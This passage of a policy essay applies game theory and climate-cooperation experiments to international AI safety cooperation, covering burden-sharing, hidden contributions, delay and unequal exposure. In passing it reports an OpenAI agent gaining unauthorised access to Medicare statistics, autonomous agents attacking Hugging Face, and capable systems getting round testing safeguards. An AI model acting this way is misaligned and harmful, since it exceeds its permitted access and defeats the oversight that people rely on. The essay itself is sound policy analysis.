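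The comparison is even less informative about the tasks that each state has to do at home. Australia could match Britain's spending and still learn nothing about an unreleased model in California or Shenzhen. The British institute has the same problem, because it needs permission from the developer or the developer's government to test such a model, however much it spends.

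## What happens when states see different amounts of danger?

A government that cannot test a model itself has to judge the danger from what a company or another government chooses to disclose. Governments with different evidence can, in good faith, want to contribute different amounts to the same protection. Even governments that agree about the danger may be unable to see what their partners are contributing. CoCom's members all feared the Soviet navy, but for years none of their governments knew that Toshiba Machine was helping it.

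### Can one state pay another to take a danger seriously?

Suppose two states could run a joint safety programme that costs each 10. An accident would cost each state 200, and the programme would halve the chance of one, but only if both states join. The first government puts the chance at 20 per cent. It expects to lose 40 without the programme and 20 with it, so it gains 20 for a cost of 10 and wants to join. The second government puts the chance at 4 per cent. It expects to lose 8 without the programme and 4 with it, so it gains only 4 and refuses.

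The second state isn't free-riding, because the programme cannot work without it and it gets no protection by staying out. By its own estimate, it would lose 6 by joining. The first state could pay it just over 6 to join and still be almost 4 better off after covering its own costs.

But this payment rewards a government for claiming to see little danger. A government that privately agreed with the 20 per cent estimate would gain 10 by joining honestly and about 16 by claiming an estimate of 4 per cent. If it claimed 1 per cent, it could ask for a payment of just over 9, and the first government would still come out slightly ahead by paying. A government can even keep its estimate low without lying, by never building an institute that can test AI models and then saying that it has seen no proof of danger.

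If the danger is real, giving the second government evidence is cheaper than paying it to join, because it would join without payment once it put the chance above 10 per cent. But it has reason to distrust what it hears from the first government, which wants the programme and would rather not pay for both states. The evidence might also show that the chance really is 4 per cent, in which case neither state should spend the money.

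The first government could test whether its partner's doubts are real by offering a bet. It pays 8 now, and the partner promises to repay 90 if an accident happens despite the programme. A government that puts the risk at 4 per cent sees only a 2 per cent chance of having to repay, which costs it 1.8 on average, so it accepts and comes out 0.2 ahead. A government that secretly puts the risk at 20 per cent expects to repay 9 on average, so it does better to join without taking the money. The scheme is weak because somebody would have to collect 90 from a state that had just lost 200.

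### Do people pay when they know the odds?

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) tested how groups behave when they must reach a shared target and know the odds of disaster if they miss it. They divided students into thirty groups of six and gave each student 40 euros. In each of ten rounds, a student could put 0, 2 or 4 euros into a common account. If the account reached 120 euros, an average of 20 per student, everyone kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, the students had a 90, 50 or 10 per cent chance of losing their remaining money, depending on the group.

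Five of the ten groups that faced a 90 per cent risk reached the target, and the other five narrowly missed it. At a 50 per cent risk, one group in ten succeeded, and at 10 per cent none did.

The groups at 10 per cent had no good reason to reach the target. If nobody paid anything, each student would keep 36 euros on average, compared with 20 if everyone paid a fair share. At 50 per cent the two choices were equally good on average. Free-riding was clearly harmful only at 90 per cent, where members of a group that paid nothing would keep an average of 4 euros each. An observer who knew only that a group had missed its target could not have told whether its members were relying on one another or had sensibly decided that the target wasn't worth reaching. An observer would have the same difficulty judging the government that puts the chance of an accident at 4 per cent.

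### What if nobody knows where the disaster begins?

The students in that experiment knew exactly how much they had to collect. In 2012 the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg found that groups cooperated just as well when they did not know how large the loss would be, but cooperation collapsed when they did not know how much they had to contribute to avoid it. A loss of between 10 and 20 euros is still worth about 15 euros to avoid, so uncertainty about its size need not change anyone's decision.

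Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, measured how much uncertainty about the threshold a group could face and still cooperate. They put 500 students into groups of ten. Each student could buy ten poker chips for the group at 10 cents each and ten more at 1 euro each. Every chip earned each member 5 cents, whoever had bought it. If the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, every member lost 15 euros. In some groups the threshold was exactly 150 chips. In others a computer picked it at random from a known range after the students had decided. Before buying, each student announced a pledge that nobody could enforce.

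| Threshold | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 chips | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | None | 55% |
| 135–165 | None | 46% |
| 100–200 | None | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145–155 condition still had at least a 30 per cent chance of escaping the loss. In the three conditions with wider ranges, only one of the thirty groups had any chance of escaping it, and that chance was 7 per cent.

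Barrett and Dannenberg had predicted that cooperation would break down between the second and third rows of the table. An expensive chip costs its buyer 95 cents after the 5 cents it earns back. If the threshold lies somewhere in a range of 10 chips, and the group has already reached that range, each further chip cuts the risk of losing 15 euros by 10 percentage points. That reduction is worth 1.50 euros to the buyer, more than the chip costs. If the range is 20 chips wide, the same chip cuts the risk by only 5 points, which is worth 75 cents, so the buyer does better to leave it to somebody else. The chip's benefit equals its cost when the range is 15.8 chips wide.

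Even with the widest range, each student would have ended up 14 euros better off if all ten had bought their full 20 chips than if nobody had bought any. Only two of the hundred students in that condition bought 20. In the questionnaire afterwards, students who faced a wide range said they had chosen their pledges mainly to encourage others to contribute, while those who faced a narrow range said they had mostly announced what they meant to do.

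Better information about the threshold may therefore have little effect until the remaining uncertainty is small, and then a large one. Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 did not make any group safe, although more students kept their word. Narrowing it from 20 to 10 made four in ten groups completely safe. An uncertain threshold still seems better than none, because *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that groups cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with no threshold.

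### How far can students stand in for governments?

The students risked a few euros and did not know who else was in their group, and those in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment played only once for real money. Governments deal with each other for decades, can punish a partner that breaks its word, and can offer money or trade in return for help, so they might cooperate better than the students did. But the students didn't have to persuade a parliament or an industry that would lose from the agreement, and everyone in a group was equally rich and faced the same risk.

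The experimenters also told everyone the same odds, so the results show what happens when a whole group faces a small or uncertain danger, but not what happens when members disagree about how large the danger is.

The range a group can tolerate also depends on the stakes. If the students had stood to lose 150 euros instead of 15, by the same calculation cooperation could have survived a range of about 158 chips, wider than any in the experiment. Governments that expected an AI disaster to be ruinous, or restraint to require little sacrifice, might cooperate even with only a rough idea of where the danger began. The calculation shows only that they could keep cooperating once they had started, since a group in which nobody contributes can also stay that way.

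### Which governments can see what a model can do?

The frontier states can best examine models before anyone else can use them. In June 2026 President Trump ordered American agencies to design a scheme under which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to advanced models before release, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article from a Geneva security policy centre. The scheme is voluntary and focuses on cybersecurity. In China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework requires tests for extreme risks before release, and national standards take a similar approach. The European Union hosts fewer leading developers, but its AI Act sets requirements for the most capable general-purpose models.

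Most other governments depend on what developers or frontier states tell them. IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan* reports that Australia set up its institute with 30 million Australian dollars and no legal powers. In September 2026 Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, said that Australia had "no federal oversight of AI models", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026). Even a frontier state knows less than its own companies. In *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026), Finlay and Costa Rica's science minister point out that most AI research and development happens in industry, out of public view.

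A government may have good reasons not to share evidence. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, warn that tests of whether a model could help build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons involve secrets about those weapons. They also give an example of knowledge that was easier to share. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authority. The locks made both countries safer, and early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. A detailed report on how a model helped design a pathogen would be much more dangerous to share.

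Governments with less access to models do not always see less danger. The leaders of Kenya, Iceland and Moldova signed the Call for Control, but the American government did not. It may have seen test results that reassured it, or it may be protecting an industry it expects to gain a great deal from. Foreign governments cannot easily tell which, because they haven't seen the results.

### Why is a threshold for AI hard to find?

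The Call asks for an institution that could bring states together when AI models cross "capability thresholds", but it does not specify those thresholds. The simplest candidate is the amount of computing used to train a model. GCSP reports that South Korean and Chinese rules use a reference point of about 10²⁶ calculations, and supports an international threshold between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷. Officials could estimate the amount of computing without running the model, but the top of that range is ten times the bottom. Better training methods also let developers get the same abilities from less computing, so any threshold would need regular revision.

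It would be more useful to know which abilities make a model dangerous, but these depend partly on how people use it. Many copies of a model working together, with internet access and plenty of time, may do things that a single copy would not do in a short test. The harm also depends on the defences of the hospitals, banks and laboratories that the model could reach, and those defences vary by country. Tests can also give false results, and according to the President of the Republic of Finland's text of the Call, capable systems have recently got round testing safeguards. Scientists cannot find the point at which people lose control of AI through repeated experiments, because each one would mean crossing it. There may be several such points, one for cyberattacks and another for biological weapons.

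Governments could agree on a limit, perhaps by adopting the computing threshold. States could then see more easily who had exceeded it and who had shown restraint. But a student who bought too few chips risked losing 15 euros, whereas a developer that slightly exceeds an agreed computing limit may suffer no harm. Governments would have to enforce an arbitrary limit themselves, because fear of disaster would not keep developers within it.

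### Did the incidents of 2026 lead to new promises?

Two incidents made the danger easier to see in 2026. On 18 June an AI agent developed by OpenAI gained unauthorised access to unpublished statistics held by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In July autonomous agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. Governments made new promises after both incidents, but had already been planning some of them.

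The leaders who launched the Call cited the attack on Hugging Face to show why it was urgent, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*. The text of the Call also mentions recent AI break-ins, without naming any. But it cites warnings from scientists and executives as well, and several heads of AI companies had called for slower development the week before. Governments had also discussed common rules at a UN meeting in Geneva in July. The American order on testing dates from June, before the attack on Hugging Face and before OpenAI discovered what its agent had done in Australia.

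Australia is a better case for finding out whether an incident changed policy, because its government announced plans before and after it learned of the breach.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | The government drops earlier proposals for mandatory rules on high-risk AI |
| July 2026 | It announces national AI standards and a new Office of AI |
| 20 August | Parliament appoints a committee to examine AI and the laws that cover it |
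| 10 September | OpenAI tells the government about the June breach |
| 21 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, signs the Call |
| November | The government promises a safety regulator and compulsory reporting of incidents |

The breach cannot explain why Australia turned towards regulation, because the government announced its standards eight weeks before it heard about the breach. Those plans were largely about other things. The most detailed promises in the July announcement, *AI in Australia's interests* by Albanese, Ayres and Charlton, concern the power and water that data centres use and the rights of artists. The parliamentary committee also had a broad remit that included copyright, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026).

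The government's promises in November fit the breach much more closely. In July Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, had said that existing agencies would share responsibility for AI safety, according to independent MP Kate Chaney's page *Labor signals stronger approach to AI risks* (2026). By November the government wanted a dedicated regulator. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the regulator could penalise companies that refuse independent checks or fail to notify the government "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents. The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered because of the breach. The breach probably caused the promise on reporting, since OpenAI had waited until 10 September to report something it discovered in August.

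The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI* reports that Charlton said only that the incident had confirmed the government's priorities. A minister has reason to say this whether or not it is true, because governments like to seem to have foreseen a problem. Other events could also have pushed Australia towards a regulator. In October it had to take down several government websites after researchers used AI to find weaknesses in a popular programming language. Albanese also linked his policy to public feeling about AI in the American midterm elections.

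Albanese himself said the direct harm in Australia was small, and OpenAI found no sign that its agent had opened patients' records. A government can therefore react strongly to a minor incident if it is embarrassing and close to home. But Australia mainly promised to make companies do more, and its new rules need parliament's approval, which cannot come before 2027. The Australian Computer Society asked where the government would find enough qualified people to test models and investigate incidents. If Australia trains them, it may also contribute more to the joint work. Neither frontier state joined the Call, although the models that caused both incidents came from an American company.

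### Why do hidden contributions encourage free-riding?

States that agree about the danger may still fail to pay for safety if they can't see one another's efforts. Suppose two states both put the chance of an accident at 20 per cent a year, and an accident would again cost each of them 200. Each can spend 10 a year on safety, which cuts the chance by 4 percentage points whatever the other does and so saves each state an average of 8 a year. Neither would spend 10 alone to save 8, but if both pay, each saves 16.

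If two states can see each other's spending, each can agree to keep paying only as long as the other does. A state that stops will save 2 in the first year, then lose 6 in every later year because its partner will have stopped too. If they can't see each other's spending, a state that secretly stops saves 2 every year while its partner keeps paying. The partner can foresee this, so it may stop first, even if the other state has been paying all along.

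This is a serious problem for AI safety because some of the most valuable contributions are secret. A government might spend heavily on classified tests, or persuade a developer to delay a dangerous model, without being able to prove either to its allies. They would see only a small public effort, just as they would from a free rider. Publishing its testing budget would help a little, but it would not show whether the tests were good or whether the government acted on the results.

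If a breach stays hidden, other governments don't learn that the danger is greater than they thought, or that a company or partner has failed to control its models. The Australian government had neither piece of information when it announced its July policy. A frontier state that conceals such failures may find it harder to get help, because partners who see less danger will contribute less. But if it discloses them, its partners may ask it to hold back its own developers.

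Some American laws reduce the temptation to hide incidents. GCSP notes that California requires developers to report critical safety incidents and that New York has set a limit of about 72 hours. Those reports go to state authorities, not to foreign governments. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia's parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to report, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Their reason may be partly commercial, because a company that reports its failures voluntarily can look more careless than a competitor that keeps quiet. Governments that share incident reports have the same problem, since the one that looks hardest for failures will probably have the most to report.

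## What happens when costs come early and harm comes late?

Even if governments shared every incident report and agreed about the danger, they could still put off paying for protection. A government pays for testing or restraint this year, but the accident this prevents might not have happened until its successors were in office.

### Why does later harm count for less?

A government discounts the future when it treats a later loss as smaller than the same loss today. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, a loss of 100 in twenty years counts as about 38 today, while a loss of 100 in three years counts as about 86. Ordinary discounting therefore weakens the case for preventing slow harms, such as climate change, much more than the case for preventing an AI accident that may be only a few years away.

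Elections can have a bigger effect than discounting. Suppose a safety programme costs 10 now and prevents an expected loss of 15 in three years. Discounted at 5 per cent a year, that loss counts as about 13, so the programme is worth its cost. But suppose ministers think they have an even chance of still being in office by then, and ignore any loss that would fall on their successors. The benefit to them is only about 6.5, so they refuse. They would refuse even if their country had no partners, so they are not free-riding, though their partners still get no help from them.

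Short horizons also weaken deals between states. In the earlier example of two states that could see each other's safety spending, a state that stopped paying saved 2 in the first year and lost 6 in every later year. A government in its last year could save the 2 and leave the losses to the next government.

### What did students do when the reward came later?

Jacquet, Hagel and colleagues (2013), in *Intra- and intergenerational discounting in the climate game*, tested how delay affects a group's willingness to pay. They adapted Milinski and colleagues' game, keeping the ten rounds, the 120-euro target and the six students with 40 euros each, but students always kept whatever they had not paid in. If the group reached the target, each student also received 45 euros. If it missed, the group had a 90 per cent chance of losing that reward.

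| Reward for reaching the target | Groups that reached it |
|---|---|
| 45 euros each, the next day | 7 of 10 |
| 45 euros each, seven weeks later | 4 of 11 |
| 45 euros per student, spent on planting oak trees | 0 of 11 |

The difference between the first two rows could be due to chance, according to *Honour, Shame and Climate Change* (Hauert, 2015), a set of slides by one of the experimenters. But the students who had to wait seven weeks for their money chose to contribute nothing significantly more often than those paid the next day, and they contributed the maximum of 4 euros less often. The failure of all the groups in the third row is very unlikely to be due to chance. *Delayed Gratification Hurts Climate Change Cooperation* (Jacquet, 2013) reports that one of these groups still collected 116 euros.

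The trees changed who benefited as well as when. If everyone paid a fair share for the next-day reward, each student went home with 65 euros, compared with an average of 44.50 if nobody paid. In the tree groups, students who paid a fair share went home with 20 euros and those who paid nothing went home with 40, because the trees would benefit other people. The experiment therefore can't show whether the students minded the delay or paying for strangers.

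Governments may face both kinds of delay. A voter who expects an AI accident in three years is in much the same position as the students who waited seven weeks, while a minister who expects to have left office by then is closer to the students who were asked to pay for trees.

### Waiting for another state to act

A government that cares about the future may still delay if it thinks another state will act first. Bliss and Nalebuff (1984), in *Dragon-slaying and ballroom dancing*, treat this as a war of attrition, a contest in which each side waits for another to act. Everyone wants the dragon slain, but whoever slays it bears the whole burden.

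Suppose two states need a common test for dangerous AI models. Either could build one for 20 and both could use it, but each loses 2 for every month without one. A state would build the test at once if it knew its partner never would, but would wait if it knew its partner was about to. Bulow (2004) points out that in contests of this kind, no time is wasted if one side acts immediately because the other never will. But two identical states have no obvious way to decide which of them should act.

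In the symmetric equilibrium, both states follow the same strategy and leave the timing partly to chance. A state loses 2 by waiting another month, but saves 20 if its partner acts during that month. The loss equals the expected saving when the partner's chance of acting is 2 ÷ 20, or about 10 per cent a month. A state would do better to wait if that chance were higher and to act if it were lower. If both states act at this rate, the chance that at least one acts is about 20 per cent a month, and the expected delay is 5 months.

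With ten states, each compares the cost of waiting with the chance that any of the other nine will act. Those nine need only a 10 per cent chance between them, so each acts with a chance of about 1.1 per cent a month. For any number of states, the formula is:

expected delay = (cost of acting ÷ monthly cost of delay) × (number of states − 1) ÷ number of states

For ten states this gives an average delay of 9 months. Each state loses 18 on average from the delay and has a one-in-ten chance of paying the 20 for the test, so its expected loss is 20, the same as if it had built the test alone on the first day. The ten states' combined expected loss is 200, although the test costs 20.

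Larger groups may do better than this if their members differ. In *Preemption contests*, Barbieri, Konrad and Malueg study groups whose members do not know one another's costs. They find that a member with given costs is more reluctant to act in a larger group, but that someone may still act sooner. This is probably because a larger group is more likely to include a member with low costs.

The contest applies to tasks that one state can do for everyone, such as building the public repository of test results planned in Paris, but not to restraint.

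### Which state gives in first?

In Bliss and Nalebuff's model, each player knows only its own cost, and the player with the lowest cost relative to its benefit acts after some delay. If the states know more about each other, the wait can be much shorter. Suppose delay costs one of the two states 4 a month instead of 2. Waiting five months would then cost it as much as building the test, while its partner would reach that point only after ten.

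Myatt (2005), in *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition*, argues that the player who seems likelier to give in will usually do so almost at once. This saves time, but it leaves the whole burden on the state that seems most worried or able to act most easily. That impression may be wrong, because the outcome in Myatt's model depends on how the players appear beforehand. Governments therefore have another reason to play down the danger, and a reason to exaggerate how hard it would be for them to act.

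A state may even prefer not to know its own costs. Morath (2011), in *Volunteering and the Strategic Value of Ignorance*, studies two players who can find out their own costs before a waiting contest begins. If neither acts by a deadline, a lottery decides who bears the cost. When the deadline is near, a player can do better by visibly choosing not to find out, because it will then wait for the lottery and the other may decide to act first. When the deadline is far off, both prefer to know.

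The lottery helps only if it comes soon. In the example with equal costs, waiting for it cuts a state's expected payment from 20 to 10, a saving worth five months of delay. If the lottery were 12 months away, neither state would act in the last five months, and the expected delay would still be five months. If it were two months away, both states would wait, and the test would be ready to build after two months. States would also need someone to make the loser pay.

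Myatt's argument does not by itself explain why states often wait a long time for each other to act. One explanation is that the states are too evenly matched for either to look weaker. Another is that the weaker state hopes its position will change. For example, a government might hold out through an election abroad, or until an accident in another country makes that country more anxious to act.

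### How far does AI move during the wait?

METR, an American research organisation, measures the length of the tasks that AI models can complete in half of their attempts, where length is the number of hours a skilled person would need. METR (2026), in *Time Horizon 1.1*, estimated that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, put the doubling time at about 4.2 months for tasks that models complete in 80 per cent of attempts.

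| Delay in the example | Growth at the slower rate | Growth at the faster rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months (two states) | 2.3 times | 3.3 times |
| 9 months (ten states) | 4.4 times | 8.4 times |

A model that can do tasks four times as long is not necessarily four times as dangerous. METR also warned in May 2026 that its tasks could no longer reliably measure anything above 16 hours, so the newest models may be improving faster or slower than the trend. Even so, a test that two governments had in mind at the start of the wait might well be too easy by the end.

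Actual agreements have taken longer than the delays in the example. In November 2023, the United States and China both signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in Britain. Three years later, the Paris Declaration still had no budget. Over roughly the same period, METR's estimates rose from about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which it evaluated in March 2026.

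Fast AI progress should shorten the wait if governments notice the rising cost of delay. If delay cost each of the two states 4 a month instead of 2, the expected delay would fall from 5 months to 2.5. But AI may do little visible damage until it does a great deal. If the governments noticed a cost of only 0.5 a month, each would have a 2.5 per cent chance of acting in any month, and the expected delay would be 20 months, however much harm was building up.

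### Who gains when a leader holds back?

Suppose a follower reaches each new level of ability six months after the leader. If the leader stops training for three months and the follower does not, the lead shrinks to three months. The leader has lost half its lead, while the follower has gained some safety from the pause without slowing down.

If the leader finishes a dangerous model but does not release it, this may protect others only until a follower releases a similar one, which in this example is six months later. That time could still be valuable if banks and hospitals used it to repair their computer systems. But they would have to know what to repair, and the leader may not want to tell everyone.

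The gap matters most for models that anyone can download, because no government can recall them. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, gave the leading model 58 points on its index in September 2026 (*Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*). The same month, the Chinese company Xiaomi claimed 46.3 for its downloadable model MiMo-V2.6-Pro, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family*. We can't convert this gap of about 12 points directly into months, because the time needed to close it depends on how fast the followers are improving.

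A pause by the leader may also slow followers that learn by studying its published methods or training on its models' answers, because they would have less to copy. A leader that keeps its best models private might then preserve more of its lead than a simple calculation would show. But a follower with its own researchers and chips would keep catching up, and a government that feared this would have little reason to pause first.

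### Promises that the next government has to keep

A government can take credit for a promise now and leave its successors to pay for it, as NATO's members could after the Wales summit. A new government may also reject its predecessor's promises, and American policy on AI shows how quickly that can happen.

In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. The next year his administration supported international rules on AI and led work on a United Nations resolution. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and his government emphasised lighter regulation and American leadership. He did not order the voluntary testing scheme until June 2026, some seventeen months later.

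Biden's order was domestic policy that a later president could lawfully cancel, so Trump did not cheat on an agreement. He had also openly opposed the order in the election he won. But a foreign government that had relied on American rules to catch dangerous models had no say in the change. If governments expect such reversals, they have less reason to start costly joint projects that will need American money or cooperation for ten years.

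Institutions seem to last better than orders. When Labour replaced the Conservatives in Britain in July 2024, it kept the institute they had founded but renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute. Trump's government also kept and renamed the American institute. An institute that survives may still change what it studies, so its partners cannot assume that the old work will continue. Policy can also reverse without a change of government, as it did when Australia returned to regulation in 2026.

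### When is it sensible to wait?

A government may have a good reason to wait if it expects better evidence soon. Suppose a safety measure costs 20 whether a state pays now or in a year, and there is a one-in-four chance that the danger is real and will cause a loss of 200 unless the state acts first. If the state can find out the truth within the year and no harm comes before then, waiting costs only 5 on average, because the state will pay the 20 only if the danger is real.

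But the harm might come during that year. In this example, waiting is still better as long as a real danger has less than a one in three chance of causing harm in that time. If the possible loss were 2,000 instead of 200, the chance would have to be below about 3 per cent. If the state could repair any early damage for 10, it should wait even if a real danger were certain to cause damage in the first year.

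Waiting is therefore imprudent when irreversible harm has a serious chance of coming before the evidence. *The AI Risk Spectrum* argues the extreme case, that people cannot use the lessons of a catastrophe that ends humanity to build better safeguards. A state can also lose its options before any harm occurs. It cannot take back a model that thousands of people have downloaded, and an agreement that two governments could have made may later need the consent of ten.

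Governments cannot count on smaller accidents to bring them together in time. Max Planck Society's *‘Extortionate’ free riders undermine climate protection* describes a climate game by Milinski and Innocenti in which groups of six suffered repeated damage. The damage did not reliably make them cooperate more, and some players held back strategically. Even with more evidence, estimates of where the danger begins may also remain too imprecise for states to cooperate.

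How a government uses a delay can help show why it is delaying, as in the debate over whether Britain was trying to gain time in the 1930s. A government that is really waiting for evidence should be funding research and tests, and should be able to name a result that would make it act. One that is waiting for its partners to pay doesn't need to do either.

Acting early can also do irreversible damage. A country that stops training advanced models may lose engineers and customers for good, and a government in a race will worry about that more than most governments would. This is a reasonable objection to a long pause by one country alone, but a much weaker one to testing models or reporting incidents, because a government can stop either if the danger proves small.

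## What happens when some states are more exposed than others?

A government that lets its developers carry on while it waits for better evidence may be risking mostly other countries' safety. Blomquist and colleagues point out that a handful of countries create most of the risk from advanced AI, but the consequences could reach every country.

In Olson and Zeckhauser's model, the more worried of two equally rich allies pays more than its share. A difference in size can outweigh this effect. Zeckhauser (2015) recalls in *Mancur Olson and the Tragedy of the Unbalanced Commons* that the Soviet Union threatened the United States less than it threatened the European allies. The United States still spent the largest share of its output on defence.

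West Germany could at least respond to the threat of a Soviet attack by raising more divisions, but a state that fears an AI model being developed abroad can't reduce the danger by restraining its own developers, because it has none.

### When another state controls the danger

Suppose a frontier state gains 50 by moving fast with a new generation of models. Moving fast also risks accidents, with an expected loss of 30 at home and 10 in each of six other states. Restraint would avoid a total expected loss of 90 and forgo the gain of 50, leaving the seven states 40 better off as a group. But the frontier state would give up 50 to avoid a loss of only 30 at home, so it refuses.

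The frontier state's decision would be the same if each of the other states stood to lose 100 instead of 10. In Olson and Zeckhauser's model, a very worried ally buys more defence, and the others benefit. Here, the worried states can't supply any restraint themselves. The frontier state keeps the whole gain and leaves two-thirds of the expected harm to others. This isn't free-riding, because the state doesn't depend on anyone else's restraint.

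The six could pay the frontier state to hold back. Any payment above 20 would make restraint worthwhile for it, and the six would avoid losses of 60. If they split a payment of 21 equally, each would pay 3.5 to avoid a loss of 10, for a net gain of 6.5. But a state would gain the full 10 if the other five covered the whole payment.

Three states could buy restraint by paying 7 each. Two states would have to pay 10.5 each, which is more than the 10 each stands to lose. Once exactly three have agreed, none has a reason to leave, since leaving would save 7 and bring back the loss of 10. The deal can therefore hold with three states paying and three free-riding, but each would rather be a free rider, so all six may wait for others to pay. A deal is harder to reach when the harm is spread across more states. If sixty states each stood to lose 1, at least 22 would have to join before paying was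 worthwhile for any of them.

The frontier state also has reason to exaggerate what it is giving up. If it claimed that moving fast was worth 75, it could ask for a little over 45, and the six would still gain by paying. Another state might even start a risky project hoping to be paid to stop.

Even after an honest deal, the states can disagree about who was generous. At a price of 21, the frontier state bears 29 of the 50 that restraint costs, or 58 per cent, but receives only a third of the benefit, so by that measure its burden is disproportionate. The six could answer that they are paying to escape a danger they did nothing to create.

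### How do unequal groups behave?

*Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change* (Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues, 2011) tested how unequal wealth affects a group that shares a risk. It used Milinski and colleagues' climate game, with a 50 per cent chance that a group missing the target would lose all its savings.

A computer chose everyone's payments in the first three of the ten rounds. In the equal groups, it took 6 euros from each student. In the unequal groups, it took 12 euros from three students and nothing from the other three, so when students began choosing their own payments, the poor had 28 euros each and the rich had 40. In half the groups of each kind, students could also announce on two occasions how much they intended to pay, but these announcements were not binding.

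| Groups that reached the target | Without announcements | With announcements |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

With only ten groups of each kind, the difference between five successes and two could easily be luck. But the payoffs suggest why unequal groups might struggle. If everyone had paid 2 euros in each remaining round, the rich would have finished with 26 euros, compared with an average of 20 if nobody paid. The poor would have finished with 14 either way, so they stood to gain only if the rich paid more than the poor did.

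In the unequal groups that succeeded, the rich paid more in the free rounds, and by the end rich and poor had each given about 20 euros. In the groups that failed, the rich gave an average of 12.83 euros and the poor 18.17, but the computer had taken 12 euros of the poor players' total. The rich therefore chose to give about twice as much as the poor, so both sides could feel that they had done more than their share. When asked afterwards whether the rich should contribute more in the free rounds, 90 per cent of the poor agreed, but only 62 per cent of the rich did.

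The first voluntary payment was a good predictor of whether a group would succeed. Rich students paid an average of 3.17 euros in groups that went on to succeed and 2.06 euros in groups that failed. They could not have been reacting to low payments by their partners, because nobody had yet made a voluntary payment, although some had seen announcements. Unequal wealth doesn't always stop a group from succeeding. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* reports that every group it studied reached its target, whether or not its members began with equal sums.

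Unequal risk is closer to the problem of exposure. In *Luck framing supports the avoidance of collective disaster*, Malthouse, Pilgrim and colleagues (2025) gave each participant £10 and formed groups of four that had to collect £24. If a group failed, its two "resilient" members had a 50 per cent chance of losing their remaining money, and its two "vulnerable" members had a 90 per cent chance.

An equal share was £6, which left a player with £4. A resilient player who paid nothing could expect to keep £5 even if the group failed, while a vulnerable one could expect only £1. But if the vulnerable had paid £8 each and the resilient £4, all four would have done better than by paying nothing and failing. The two kinds of player actually paid similar amounts, so the resilient used their stronger position less than self-interest would suggest.

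How players had become vulnerable mattered more. When a lottery decided who was vulnerable, 76 per cent of groups reached the target, compared with only 40 per cent when vulnerability depended on how well players did in a task. Governments could have a similar argument about AI. A state with poorly protected hospitals may call itself unlucky because it did not build the models that threaten them, while a frontier state may reply that the vulnerable state should have spent more on security.

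Earlier results were mixed. According to Malthouse and colleagues, Reindl (2022) found that groups with unequal risks succeeded as often as others, but that the more vulnerable players paid more. Mahajan and colleagues (2022) found that people with unequal risks were less likely to reach an agreement, although the safer ones did not exploit their partners.

Other experiments combined unequal risk with unequal wealth. In one, cooperation collapsed when the poorer members also faced the greater risk, because the rich, being safer, contributed proportionally less. Players who were sceptical about climate change also cooperated less. The combination of poverty and greater risk is the most worrying one for AI, since a rich frontier state may also be the best defended.

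In all these games, however, every player could contribute to the common fund and no player had created the danger. The games are therefore a better guide to how states might divide the cost of research, or of a payment for restraint, than to whether a frontier state would hold back.

### Why is there no obvious fair share?

Zeckhauser explains the difficulty with a story about four farmers who share a pasture. Each has four sheep, but the pasture can feed only twelve. They can easily agree to keep three each, because none can give a good reason for keeping more than the others.

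Suppose four farmers share a pasture that grows 140 units of grass a day, but their animals eat 200. The first farmer is old and has three sheep, which eat 30 units. He says he should give up nothing, because an equal share of the grass would be 35. The second has six sheep and replies that the old man has been grazing his for years. The third raises a larger breed and says his animals produce more value from the same grass. The fourth keeps an elephant that eats more than half of what the pasture grows, but he earns a great deal from giving rides and says the whole economy depends on him. Each argument has some merit, and each favors the farmer who makes it. They never agree on who should cut back, so the overgrazing continues until the pasture is ruined.

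Zeckhauser applies this to climate talks. In his figures for 2011, the United States emitted about two and a half times as much per person as China, but China emitted about four times as much per dollar of income. A limit based on population would favour China, and one based on income would favour the United States. The two countries also have reason to dispute the starting year, because China's emissions had more than tripled since 1990.

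Negotiators on AI could have the same trouble dividing the cost of independent testing. A state that hosts developers might want to divide it by number of users, which would spread it around the world. A state that hosts none might prefer to divide it by the developers' revenue. A state that started late could ask to count the profits that others had already made. Each government may sincerely believe in the rule that costs it least.

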